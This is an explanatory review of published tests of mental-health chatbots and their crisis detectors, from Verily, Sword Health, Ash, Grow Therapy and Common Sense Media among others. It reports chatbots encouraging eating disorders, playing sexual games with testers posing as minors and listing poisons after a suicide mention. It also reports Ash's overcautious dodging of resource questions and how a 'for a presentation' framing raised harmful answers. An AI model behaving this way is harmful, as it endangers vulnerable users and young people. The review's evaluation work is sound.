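The guardrail scored an F1 of 0.99 on synthetic examples that the developers had held back from training. That score requires a recall of at least 0.97, so the guardrail missed at most about 3% of the dangerous replies in that test. Changing the style of the examples more than tripled the miss rate, to about 11% on the handmade set, where recall was around 0.89.

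The handmade set is probably closer to the cases that worry clinicians, but ROOST's announcement doesn't say how large the set is. If it contained 27 dangerous replies and the guardrail caught 24, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 0.72 to 0.96. If the guardrail caught 240 out of 270, the interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.92. ROOST also says the guardrail's recall on suicide assistance is consistently better than that of general-purpose guardrails, but the announcement gives no figures for the comparison.

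Mila and ROOST are much more explicit than the hackathon team about what remains to be done. ROOST lists tests on real chatbot output, better use of context and support for longer conversations as future work, and plans versions for more languages. In its announcement, Mila (2026) calls the beta "not a finished answer" and says the guardrail checks replies one at a time and doesn't replace crisis support, professional care or human review. The single-reply limit matters because a reply such as "yes, that would be enough" is harmless after a question about pasta but potentially lethal after a question about pills, and a filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish the two cases.

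The release also lets outside developers test the guardrail on other examples and report the results. The partners published the model, the prompts that generated its training data, and a model card, which is a document describing a model's training, testing and limitations.

Even so, both announcements describe the guardrail as a model that "prevents" chatbots from encouraging or directing youth suicide. A filter with a recall of 0.89 on difficult cases misses about one in nine of them, and it prevents nothing unless a developer connects it to a chatbot and blocks the replies it flags. Elsewhere Mila writes that the tool's role is to "help detect and flag" such replies, which is accurate, but a news editor would probably quote the stronger claim.

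### Hundreds of scenarios, no published results

University projects last longer than a week, but the public may learn less about how they were tested. *MSIM team designs guardrails for mental-health chatbot* (Lyke, 2026) describes two teams of master's students at the University of Washington who worked on He@lio, a chatbot for distressed teenagers. Local teenagers proposed the chatbot in 2021 and built the first version. The nonprofit Compassion8Innovation, which sponsors the project with funding from Amazon, asked the students to help make the chatbot effective and safe.

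Starting in January 2026, the students researched teenagers' mental health problems, rewrote prompts, entered hundreds of mental health scenarios, and went through several rounds of safety testing and revision. Lyke's article, a news story from the students' own school, doesn't report the results of those tests or who decided what counted as a good answer from the chatbot.

Publishing the results would turn this work into a bench test that others could assess. If the students had entered 300 scenarios and found no dangerous reply, the true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 1%, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. That rate would mean many failures for a chatbot that handled thousands of serious conversations, but a sponsor would know what the testing had ruled out.

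He@lio assures teenagers that it won't share their information with a third party, but it also flags severe cases so that a person can step in. The students were open about this conflict, and one called privacy "the elephant in the room". Even a detector with perfect recall wouldn't resolve it, because somebody would still have to decide whom to call and what to tell the teenager beforehand. The article describes the chatbot as still in development, and the unresolved conflict is a good reason to keep describing it that way.

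### What happens after the demonstration

Most hackathon projects don't last long enough for anyone to do the missing tests. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) followed 592 projects from 73 in-person events in spring 2018. They took the projects from Devpost, a website where hackathon teams post their work, and looked for commits (recorded changes to a project's code).

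| Time since the event | Projects with commits |
|---|---|
| Any time afterwards | 35.3% |
| By day 6 | 17.1% |
| After five months | 3.6% |

More than half of the teams had written that they intended to continue, and most of those wanted to add features, but few followed through. If the 80 teams at the Kids Help Phone event behaved the same way, about three would still have been changing their code five months later. Presumably fewer went on to test with clinicians or users, since any commit, even a typo fix, counts as a code change.

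These figures could understate continuation. Nolte and colleagues tracked only the code repository that each team had linked, so a project that moved to a company's private repository would look abandoned. A health charity waiting for results might keep more projects alive than a typical student event does. In the 2018 data, teams that won one of a few prizes at a large event were more likely to continue through the first week. Survival over several months was more closely associated with a range of skills in the team, a good match between those skills and the project, and plans to find users or funding.

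Across 22,183 hackathon projects on Devpost, about a third of the code that teams wrote during the events later appeared in other projects, mostly small ones. This counts only exact copies, so actual reuse is probably higher. Many of the original authors did not know that anyone was using their code.

A crisis detector's file may be shared without the report that explains its weaknesses. A developer who finds the detector two years later may read "deployment-ready" and an F1 of 0.885 in a summary, with nobody left on the project to mention the 22 false alarms. An abandoned prototype also never gets the correction that a working team would eventually make.

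### Why contests encourage strong claims, and how much to tolerate

Before the event, Mila and Bell told teams that the panel would judge safety, user experience and data quality. Mila later listed the criteria as technical performance, a written report and a live presentation. The last two depend on how well a team explains itself, which favours a confident pitch. Judges also had little chance to check the details. If a judge needed half an hour to read one report and compare its test sets, 80 reports would take 40 hours.

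A deadline makes this worse even when everyone is honest. A team can improve a score in an afternoon by changing a threshold, but to get conversations labeled by a clinician, it has to email people and find one willing to help. When time runs out, the team puts its best score so far on the summary page. There is no direct evidence that strong wording won prizes at this event, and the team whose report appears above was not among the three winners.

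There is a good case for tolerating some exaggeration at a hackathon. Everyone involved knows that the tools are a week old. The rules forbade the data that a stronger claim would require, and nobody connected the detector to a real helpline because of a slide. Hackathons also bring new people into safety work, and some of them would stay away if every sentence had to satisfy a regulator. Eighty cautious reports with no useful ideas would be a poor result for Kids Help Phone.

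That case is weaker once the report is on the public web, where readers don't know the conventions of a hackathon. It is weaker still because this team addressed the claim to a real buyer, putting "deployment-ready" under the heading "Why this matters for KHP". Mila plans to draw on all 80 teams' work for the helpline's chatbot. Mila's specialists will presumably test anything they adopt, but a developer elsewhere who copies the code may not.

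Even a student team can be expected to report its test results and their limits, and contest organisers could ask for this in their rules. The summary page could have read: "On the organisers' 94 conversations, our version with a language-model check caught 36 of 42 high-risk cases and wrongly flagged 22 of 52 others. No clinician has checked our training labels, and we have not tested the system with real users." A helpline manager reading this would have known what to ask next, and the project would still have been respectable for a week's work.

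## How good is the evidence companies publish about their own tools?

Some companies publish detailed tests of their own safety tools, usually with clinicians' labels, error counts and a list of limitations. This is much better evidence than an app store description or a hackathon summary page. But most of it comes from simulated messages, and the studies of real users provide little information about the crises the tools missed.

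Joe Zhang, head of data science at the London AI Centre, is harsher about health AI in general. In *Experts caution against 'snake oil' claims in AI research* (Digital Health News, 2026), he complained that developers may test a tool only on the data they built it with, and that they evaluate it themselves. The complaint about self-evaluation applies to every company study of this kind, but the one about data is less often fair, since Verily and Sword Health also tried their detectors on other people's data.

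### Verily's near-perfect score

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily and claimed "robust, generalizable performance". The filter is a language model instructed to recognise suicide risk, psychosis, abuse and other emergencies in a single message.

For the main test, the team used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them crisis messages. Two licensed clinicians, both Verily employees, labelled the messages and agreed on almost all of them. The team then repeated the test on 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, again half of them crisis messages, and compared the filter with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

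| | Verily's simulated messages | NVIDIA's public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Crises that Verily's filter caught | 891 of 900 | 390 of 397 |
| Harmless messages that it flagged | 7 of 900 | 56 of 397 |
| Recall of Verily's filter | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| Recall of OpenAI's filter | 0.419 | 0.882 |
| Recall of NVIDIA's filter | 0.759 | 0.907 |

Recall held up well on the outside data, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14%. The rate was probably lower on Verily's own data because the harmless messages there concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results, which few people would confuse with a crisis. The crises in that set were also easy to spot, since 91% stated the danger outright. A filter in real use has to tell a suicidal person from someone who is miserable but safe, and Verily's own test seems to have included few such cases. Verily's team also appears to have developed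 the filter with the dataset used in that test.

The Verily filter's lead over OpenAI's in recall shrank from 57 percentage points to 10. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the general-purpose filters don't cover all of Verily's crisis categories, so some of the 57-point gap reflects what each company set out to detect.

Two clinicians, one of whom worked for Verily, changed 55 labels in the NVIDIA data before it was used. Correcting a dataset is reasonable, but the filter made 63 errors on this data, close to the number of changed labels, so the result depends partly on the clinicians' decisions.

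Nelson and colleagues did not test the filter on whole conversations, languages other than English, messages from patients, or people trying to evade it, and they list all of these as limitations or future work. They still call the filter "well-suited for deployment" in settings such as clinical triage, but later describe adversarial tests and validation on patient data as "essential before deployment in healthcare contexts". The second statement fits the evidence, but a salesperson would probably quote the first.

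### What an AUROC of 0.982 means

Sword Health's main figure for MindGuard is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of up to 0.982. MindGuard gives each message a risk score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible alarm threshold.

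Farinhas and colleagues sensibly chose AUROC because different services will want different thresholds. But each service has to pick one threshold, and the results at that threshold can look quite different, so an AUROC of 0.982 doesn't mean that MindGuard catches 98.2% of crises.

The team's test set has about 42 unsafe messages and 1,092 safe ones. At a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard model flags 3.1% of the safe ones. It therefore catches about 38 unsafe messages, misses 4 and raises 34 false alarms, so roughly half its alarms are real. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, the closest competitor, would raise about 72 false alarms at the same recall. Halving the false alarms would be a real help to reviewers, although the two models' AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.970, look almost identical.

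Farinhas and colleagues report a 2- to 26-fold reduction in false positives. The 26-fold figure comes from a comparison with a model that flagged 82% of safe messages, and nobody would deploy it at that threshold. The 2-fold figure is the useful one, but it is uncertain because the 42 unsafe messages come from only 17 conversations. Messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 42 separate cases would. The psychologists who labelled the set also disagreed about roughly 64 messages, more than the 42 they finally labelled unsafe.

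In a separate test, a language model played a patient who gradually revealed a crisis in each of 725 conversations. The chatbot continued without a safety response in 25.1% of conversations without MindGuard and 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard model. These figures are for a chatbot running on the language model GLM-4.6. The same model had played the patients in MindGuard's training conversations, labelled their messages, and judged the results of this test. As with the hackathon team's labels, MindGuard could have learned to repeat that model's mistakes without the test showing it.

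### Catching the conversation but missing the moment

Sword Health's next study, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that combines a detector based on the MindGuard approach with a second model that checks each alarm. When the second model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for responding. The team tested the system on 400 simulated conversations and scored it against labels from five licensed psychologists.

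The system recognised risk in 92% of the conversations where the psychologists saw it, but in only 57% of the individual risky messages. The figures can differ this much because a system that misses the first risky message in a conversation may catch the next. Areias and colleagues attribute some of the gap to the difficulty of saying exactly where risk begins, and the psychologists did often choose different messages. Even so, the message-level results help show how early the system detects risk.

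| First alarm, compared with the psychologists' label | Conversations, out of 264 |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 (2%) |
| Same message | 146 (55%) |
| One message later | 37 (14%) |
| Two or more messages later | 55 (21%) |
| Never | 21 (8%) |

The 92% figure counts the 55 late alarms as successes. Some of these would be failures in practice, because a real patient may close the app after the second poor reply, while a simulated one keeps typing until the script ends.

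The study also examines what the chatbot wrote after an alarm, which most detector papers leave out. Psychologists rated the replies without knowing that there were two versions. The team estimates that the chance of an appropriate response rose from 63% to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The system's detector had a recall of 0.88 on two outside datasets of single messages. None of the conversations involved a real patient.

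### How 94% accuracy can hide missed cases

ASTRA is a monitor that reads a finished conversation and reports dangerous behaviour by the user or the chatbot. A university hospital team built it, but the evaluation has much the same form as a company's evaluation of its own tool. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation based on 100 conversations written by three clinicians at Rush University Medical Center. Two other staff members labelled the conversations for eight kinds of behaviour, and a third person settled disagreements.

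Szoke and colleagues report accuracy above 0.90 in every category, while recall ranged from 0.55 to 1.00. The counts below fit their published ratios.

| Behaviour | Cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Accuracy of a program that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User indicates thoughts of self-harm | 21 of 21 | 0 of 79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm or responds badly to it | 17 of 23 | 0 of 77 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
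| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 17 of 25 | 1 of 75 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| The same, in the second 50 conversations only | 6 of 11 | 0 of 39 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In the last row, ASTRA missed five of the 11 inappropriate chatbots and was still 90% accurate, because it was right about all 39 conversations without the problem.

The second row is more worrying because a clinic would buy a monitor like this largely to find out when its chatbot mishandles self-harm, and ASTRA missed six of the 23 conversations where that happened. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The perfect score for users' own thoughts of self-harm is encouraging, especially since the clinicians wrote about half of the risk behaviours to be subtle.

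The labellers worked from the same written instructions as ASTRA, so a gap in those instructions could have led both to overlook the same behaviour. After the first 50 conversations, Szoke and colleagues noticed that the instructions omitted harm to minors and added it. They also write that the findings are not evidence that ASTRA is ready for real-world use. A prototype team loses very little by including such a statement in a paper that reports promising results.

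### When crises are rare, most alarms are false

Verily's test sets were half crises, but crises are far rarer in a real service. The hypothetical detector described earlier, with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, has a precision of about 95% on a test set that is half crises. Suppose it screens 100,000 conversations, 500 (0.5%) of them crises.

- It catches 450 crises and misses 50.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the 99,500 harmless conversations, which is 4,975 false alarms.
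- Its precision is 450 ÷ 5,425, or about 8%.

With 500 crises in 100,000 messages or conversations, there are 199 harmless ones for every crisis, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. The published figures give similar results when projected onto that rate.

| Published result | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter, on its own simulated messages | 495 | 5 | 796 | 38% |
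| Verily's filter, on the NVIDIA dataset | 491 | 9 | 14,030 | 3% |
| MindGuard at 90% recall, single messages | 450 | 50 | 3,085 | 13% |
| Sword Health's later system, whole conversations | 460 | 40 | 14,925 | 3% |

These projections may be too pessimistic, because they assume that everyday conversations are as hard to classify as the harmless cases in the tests. Areias and colleagues based their harmless cases on posts about mental health problems, whereas many real conversations are about sleep or a difficult boss, so specificity could be higher in real use. The projections still show that a buyer can't infer the workload from recall or AUROC. Nelson and colleagues made a similar calculation for their filter and concluded that people would have to review its alarms.

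Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it adds a hotline number to the screen, showing the number unnecessarily 4,975 times may be acceptable in order to reach 450 people in crisis. If a counsellor has to spend five minutes on each alarm, the 5,425 alarms would take about 450 hours.

Some companies add a second, slower model to check the first one's alarms. In the worked example, a second model that removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones would raise precision from 8% to about 46%. It would also raise the number of missed crises from 50 to about 72, because it would dismiss some true alarms.

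### Twenty thousand real conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. The chatbot is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans what users write and displays a crisis banner.

The team drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had offered crisis resources. The other three users, who had mentioned self-injury but not suicide, received neither a banner nor crisis resources.

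This is good evidence for having two layers. Even if all 456 of the classifier's detections were correct, it missed at least 80 of 536 real cases (15%), and the chatbot handled nearly all of those missed cases.

The headline failure rate of 0.38% is less convincing. It divides the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 in which the clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Stamatis and colleagues define their main measure as a share of the cases that clinicians confirmed. There were 80 of those, which gives a rate of 3.8%. That figure is too high because it leaves out every case the classifier caught. If all the cases it caught were real, the rate would be 3 of 536, or 0.6%. The failure rate among the cases that the audit found is therefore between 0.6% and 3.8%.

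It also excludes any case that the judge failed to flag. To look for such cases, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. The team concludes from this that failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all conversations.

That limit is only weakly reassuring because just 1% of the sample involved any risk. A failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations could mean failure in half of the risky ones, and zero failures in six risky conversations can't rule out a failure rate of around 46%. To show that Ash fails fewer than 5% of at-risk users, the team would need about 60 at-risk conversations without a failure. Finding that many would mean reviewing about 6,000 conversations at random, which is a lot of reading but feasible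 for a company.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues described the three failures as "edge cases" rather than true misses. There is some support for that view, since one of those users had written that the urge to cut went away after the conversation. But a company that decides afterwards which failures count can find reasons to exclude most of them. The revised version counts all three and adds the random sample, and both changes make it much more credible.

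The team also ran published safety tests on Ash without its classifier. A language model judged 6.2% of Ash's answers about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to be harmful, compared with 17% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Adding "This is for a presentation" to the self-harm questions raised Ash's rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 10%. Some of Ash's caution may be unhelpful. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time, while the other models did so at least 74% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding a direct answer isn't necessarily safer.

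### 350,000 conversations without a count of missed crises

The largest dataset gives the least information about how well a tool detects risk. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of the US company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it over ten months. A separate safety model checks every message, and if it detects a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation for quality, and clinicians read a selection.

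The main result is that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the scoring model had flagged as in those it hadn't. This helps the company decide what to read first, but the ratio doesn't show how common the problem is. The rates could be 4% and 1%, or they could be 80% and 20%, which would mean that one in five unflagged conversations was poor.

Scult and colleagues don't report how many crises occurred, how many the safety model missed, or how many conversations clinicians read. They write that the company adjusted its thresholds after too many users with panic-like symptoms were sent to crisis resources, and that this didn't weaken detection of real danger, but they give no figures. They do report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations. However, a language model made that judgment, there was no comparison group,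 and people often end conversations politely.

The paper mainly describes how to organise oversight, and it is useful for that. For example, reviewers found that the coach increasingly took the client's side in personal conflicts. The team traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could remember, and shortening its memory helped. But the figure of 352,649 is the number of conversations the company hosted, not the sample size of a safety test.

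### What only a company can see

Outsiders can open an account and pretend to be a patient, but they can't read what thousands of real users write. One Ash user invented a code that used shapes for self-harm and colours for the strength of the urge. The classifier missed the later coded messages, while the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Few people writing test messages would have thought of such a code. Companies can also measure how rare crises are in their own service, and nobody can estimate precision without that figure.

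The authors' stake in the result weakens this evidence. Eight of the Verily paper's nine authors reported both employment and equity in the company, and three of the Grow Therapy paper's five authors work at that company. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and several of the most damaging figures above come from the companies' own papers. Unpublished studies may be a larger problem. A company chooses the test data, the competitors and the threshold, and it can usually decline to publish an embarrassing result.

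A company that uses its own detector to look for missed crises also tends to find only the kinds that the detector can already recognize. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a crisis detector at the telehealth company Cerebral, where crises made up less than 1% of patients' messages in 2021 and 2022. To save labelling effort, the team first removed every message that contained none of 275 common crisis terms, such as "hopelessness". The detector was therefore never tested or used on those messages. A patient who wrote "I've given the dog to my sister" might have been in serious danger, but missing that message would not have lowered the detector's measured recall. Companies can avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages, as Slingshot did on a small scale.

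None of these studies tracked what happened to users afterward. The Ash team counted a case as a success if the user received crisis resources, whether or not the user called anyone. Grow Therapy is unusually well placed to do better, because each client has a therapist who receives the alerts and meets the client again. The company could ask therapists which alerts were justified and which crises the coach missed and they learned about only in the next session.

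## What have independent tests of mental health apps found?

Outside testers have found serious failures in most of the mental health chatbots they examined, including one backed by dozens of published studies. Their tests are especially useful for checking specific promises, because anyone with an account can see whether a crisis feature works when a user needs it. They are much less useful for measuring how often an app fails.

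### Five apps and a set of fictional children

The most detailed test is *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The nonprofit worked with Brainstorm, a mental health innovation lab at Stanford Medicine. Between January 15 and April 29, 2026, the nonprofit's researchers had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps while posing as young people aged 8 to 15. Psychiatrists from the lab then read all the transcripts.

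Three of the apps, Wysa, Youper and Earkick, were consumer products that people could use without a professional. The other two reach students through schools. Alongside's chatbot, a cartoon llama, teaches coping skills and alerts school staff to serious distress. On Sonar, students text with trained human coaches, and an AI system suggests replies to the coaches.

The test conversations covered 13 conditions and problems, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Researchers started with ordinary troubles such as school stress and moved on to emergencies. They stated the danger in one message, revealed it gradually, or mentioned it and then took it back.

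Common Sense Media rated Sonar a minimal risk, Alongside a low risk and Wysa's consumer app an unacceptable risk. It published no scores for Earkick and Youper because both left the app stores in April, but it lists both as unacceptable in a guide for parents. Youper disappeared shortly after all five companies received the preliminary findings, though the timing alone doesn't show that the findings were the reason. The two apps had reported more than 3 million users in total, who got no notice or referral to other care.

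### What the apps offered and what testers saw

| Product | Safeguard or assurance | What testers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Wysa | A crisis pathway for users who mention self-harm or suicide | A user could leave it by choosing "You misunderstood", and the app asked nothing further |
| Wysa | A safety plan to use in a crisis | The app could not find a plan that the tester had made earlier that day |
| Wysa | A minimum age of 13 | The app required no login and never asked the user's age |
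| A consumer app that the assessment doesn't name | "Private and confidential" conversations | The privacy policy allowed the company to share data with service providers and use it for marketing |
| Alongside | Alerts to school staff about serious distress | Staff followed up simulated crises on all three test accounts, but the system marked at least one suicidal disclosure "Risk Level: None" |
| Sonar | A trained person writes every message | A staff member phoned the emergency contact within 15 minutes and stayed in touch with the student |

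Wysa failed most seriously when warning signs built up over a conversation. One tester told the app that vomiting made them feel better, and later mentioned red marks on their knuckles, which clinicians recognise as a sign of repeated self-induced vomiting. Wysa offered breathing exercises and asked how the tester felt about changes in their running and eating. It began its crisis procedure only after the tester mentioned a laxative by name. In one exchange, after several such signs, it congratulated the tester on losing weight, which a self-help book would not have done.

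The app also treated signs of mania and psychosis as creativity or enthusiasm. With a tester posing as a 13-year-old, it played a game in which it claimed to have had a one-night stand. It also encouraged romantic messages from a tester posing as a minor. Researchers had started these exchanges through normal conversation, not elaborate attempts to trick the app. Common Sense Media did give Wysa credit for reliably telling users that it was software.

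Wysa has the most published research of any app in the assessment, with dozens of peer-reviewed papers. It also has an FDA designation for its work with adults who have chronic pain and depression. Much of the research is observational and concerns particular groups of adults, such as orthopaedic patients. In one small randomised trial, adults with chronic diseases became less depressed and anxious over four weeks with the app. The trial didn't test whether the app recognises an eating disorder in a teenager, so its result can be sound even if the app misses one.

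### What changed when people stood behind the AI

The AI in the school products also missed warning signs. Common Sense Media attributes these products' better ratings mainly to the people who could catch what the AI missed. When researchers simulated crises on Alongside and Sonar, someone phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. In the most serious simulation on Alongside, staff began the reporting procedure that US law requires when a child may be in danger.

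The "Risk Level: None" label is a serious fault because it appears on the dashboard where school counsellors read alerts and could keep them from opening the message. A counsellor who did open it could still have recognised the danger, but one with 40 alerts and an hour to read them would probably start with those marked high risk.

Alongside also failed to alert schools consistently about eating disorders. The company told Common Sense Media that messages about purging or unsafe weight loss now trigger an immediate alert, but the testers hadn't confirmed this when they published. The company's description of the change doesn't mention the faulty risk label. Elsa Friis, Alongside's director of product and clinical care, later said the company had implemented the evaluation's recommendations, according to Malinsky's CNBC story *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report*.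 Those recommendations include reviewing how the system assigns risk levels, so a retest could check whether the label is fixed.

Sonar's rating is evidence for human coaching with AI assistance, not for a safer chatbot, because students never talk to the AI. Sonar's safety therefore depends heavily on staffing. Sonar says a coach has about 15 active conversations on average and 30 or more in some busy hours, and that 77% of its young users write late at night or early in the morning. A few successful simulations can't show how quickly a tired coach with 30 conversations would notice a crisis.

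No peer-reviewed study has measured Sonar's effects. The company reports a 33% reduction in referrals to clinicians at partner schools, which could mean that fewer students needed a clinician or that fewer of the students who needed one were referred.

### How fair was the test to Wysa?

Wysa's founder and chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, told CNBC that the consumer app is a "bounded, evidence-based self-help tool for adults" and not a crisis service. She pointed out that the testers had not assessed Wysa's separate product for children, which schools and health services provide. The company also said it had addressed the problem with retrieving safety plans.

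Common Sense Media tested Wysa by posing as children, although the app is meant mainly for adults. Teenagers are still among its expected users, because its terms of service allow users from age 13 and Apple's store rates it as suitable from age 9. Several of the failures also don't depend on age. An adult with bulimia needs a doctor too, and an adult who mentions suicide and then takes it back still needs a follow-up question. The romantic and sexual exchanges, however, are much worse with a child than with an adult.

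Common Sense Media compared the consumer apps with the Columbia scale, a set of questions clinicians use to assess suicide risk, and with a six-step method for safety planning. Aggarwal's point that Wysa isn't a crisis service reasonably answers the strictest criticisms, since a self-help app need not do everything a clinician does. But Wysa chose to offer a crisis pathway and a safety plan, and users will rely on them regardless of the terms of service.

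The assessment has limits. Common Sense Media writes that apps "consistently" missed eating disorders and that Wysa "rarely" mentioned a trusted adult, but it doesn't publish counts or failure rates. If the 3,100 exchanges were spread evenly over the five apps and 13 conditions, there would be about 48 exchanges for each condition on each app, or around five conversations of ten exchanges. That is enough to find a recurring fault but too few to estimate a rate precisely. Researchers used one account per app, except for Alongside, where they used three.

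According to its web page, the full PDF contains every test prompt and result, but the 60-page document shows only selected exchanges. Some of the worst behaviour, such as listing poisonous household chemicals after a user mentioned suicide, came from an app identified only as "one consumer app". Publishing the transcripts would fix both problems and let other clinicians check the ratings.

Some of the assessment's language also goes further than transcripts can support. Common Sense Media writes that Wysa's behaviour towards minors would look like grooming in a human relationship "even if that is not the intent", but elsewhere says that none of it is "likely to be accidental". Transcripts can't show what the app's makers intended. The test also involved no real teenagers, so it can't show how many the apps have harmed or helped.

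Common Sense Media's AI institute receives money from industry, including from some companies whose products it evaluates, and says that companies have no influence over its tests or scores. It is still considerably more independent than the company studies, which were written mostly by people who worked for the seller.

### Twenty-nine chatbots and one script

In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbots the same series of messages, based on the Columbia scale, which makes the chatbots easier to compare. The simulated user began by feeling very depressed and by the end was about to take an overdose. All 29 were apps advertised as mental health support, according to *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, an article from the researchers' own institution, Wroclaw Medical University.

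None of the 29 chatbots met the researchers' initial criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen (52%) met relaxed criteria for a marginal one, and the responses of the other 14 (48%) were inadequate. The criteria included giving the correct emergency number, recommending a specialist and being clear about the chatbot's limits. Wroclaw Medical University reports that most chatbots gave US emergency numbers. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only just over half gave the right number.

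The result of zero out of 29 probably depends partly on how strictly the test required a correct emergency number. The requirement is reasonable, because a wrong number can be useless in an emergency. But a chatbot that recognised the danger, told the user to call for help at once and gave the wrong country's number did much better than one that missed the danger. The split between 15 marginal and 14 inadequate chatbots is therefore more informative than the overall result.

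Predicting suicide is hard even for clinicians. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which predictions from risk factors alone were only slightly better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to identify which sad users are in danger, but it doesn't excuse the failures in this test, because the user had stated the danger outright by the last message.

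### A crisis banner that appeared in 4 of 14 cases

Researchers can also use fixed messages to find out what triggers a safeguard. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the product through its web interface from January 9 to 11. Most of the work concerned physical illness, but the researchers also checked when the product displayed a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US suicide and crisis line.

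The researchers wrote seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, for a total of 14 cases. One version gave only the person's symptoms and history, and the other added medical findings such as lab results. The researchers then varied each case in 16 ways, such as changing the patient's race or sex or adding a friend's reassurance, and collected 224 responses. The banner appeared for four of the 14 cases. It did not appear in any of the 160 responses to the other ten.

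The clearest result comes from a case about a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal lab results. Normal lab results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so this is strong evidence that irrelevant details could stop the banner from appearing.

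Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the banner as "paradoxically inverted", meaning that it appeared more reliably for people who had no method in mind than for those who did. The evidence for this is weaker. One of the six cases with an identified method triggered the banner, compared with three of the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The 224 responses add little evidence because the 16 variants of each case are nearly the same message.

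Users could still get useful advice when the banner didn't appear. In both versions of the overdose case, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians who set the standard considered either that or going to an emergency department acceptable. The researchers required every answer to include one of four urgency levels, and they didn't test whether a more natural question would have changed when the banner appeared.

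The study's best-known figure, that the product underestimated 52% of emergencies, comes from 64 responses about two scenarios, asthma and a complication of diabetes. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned asthma. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the product underestimated none. The 52% is therefore evidence of a serious problem with one kind of asthma attack rather than a general rate for emergencies.

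### Conversations that become more dangerous

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a language model play the user, so that their test, unlike the two fixed tests, could adapt to the chatbot's replies. They built 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each profile three times with each of nine general-purpose models, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second language model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

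Concern rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with signs of mania or psychosis. The published counts imply that at least 482 of the 720 conversations (67%) with eight of the models contained a reply that scored 7 or more. The ninth model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave such a reply in 2 of 90 conversations. The team instructed the simulated user to steer the chatbot towards a failure, so these are not rates for ordinary users.

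The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also be too favourable, because the same model played the users and scored the individual replies. The team found that models tend to score their own output more leniently. When OpenAI's GPT-5 did both jobs instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still below the 3.02 of the next-best model, GPT-5, but the comparison is rough because the 3.02 came from the original scorer. One of the team's institutions is Microsoft AI, whose parent company sells a competing chatbot that was not among the nine.

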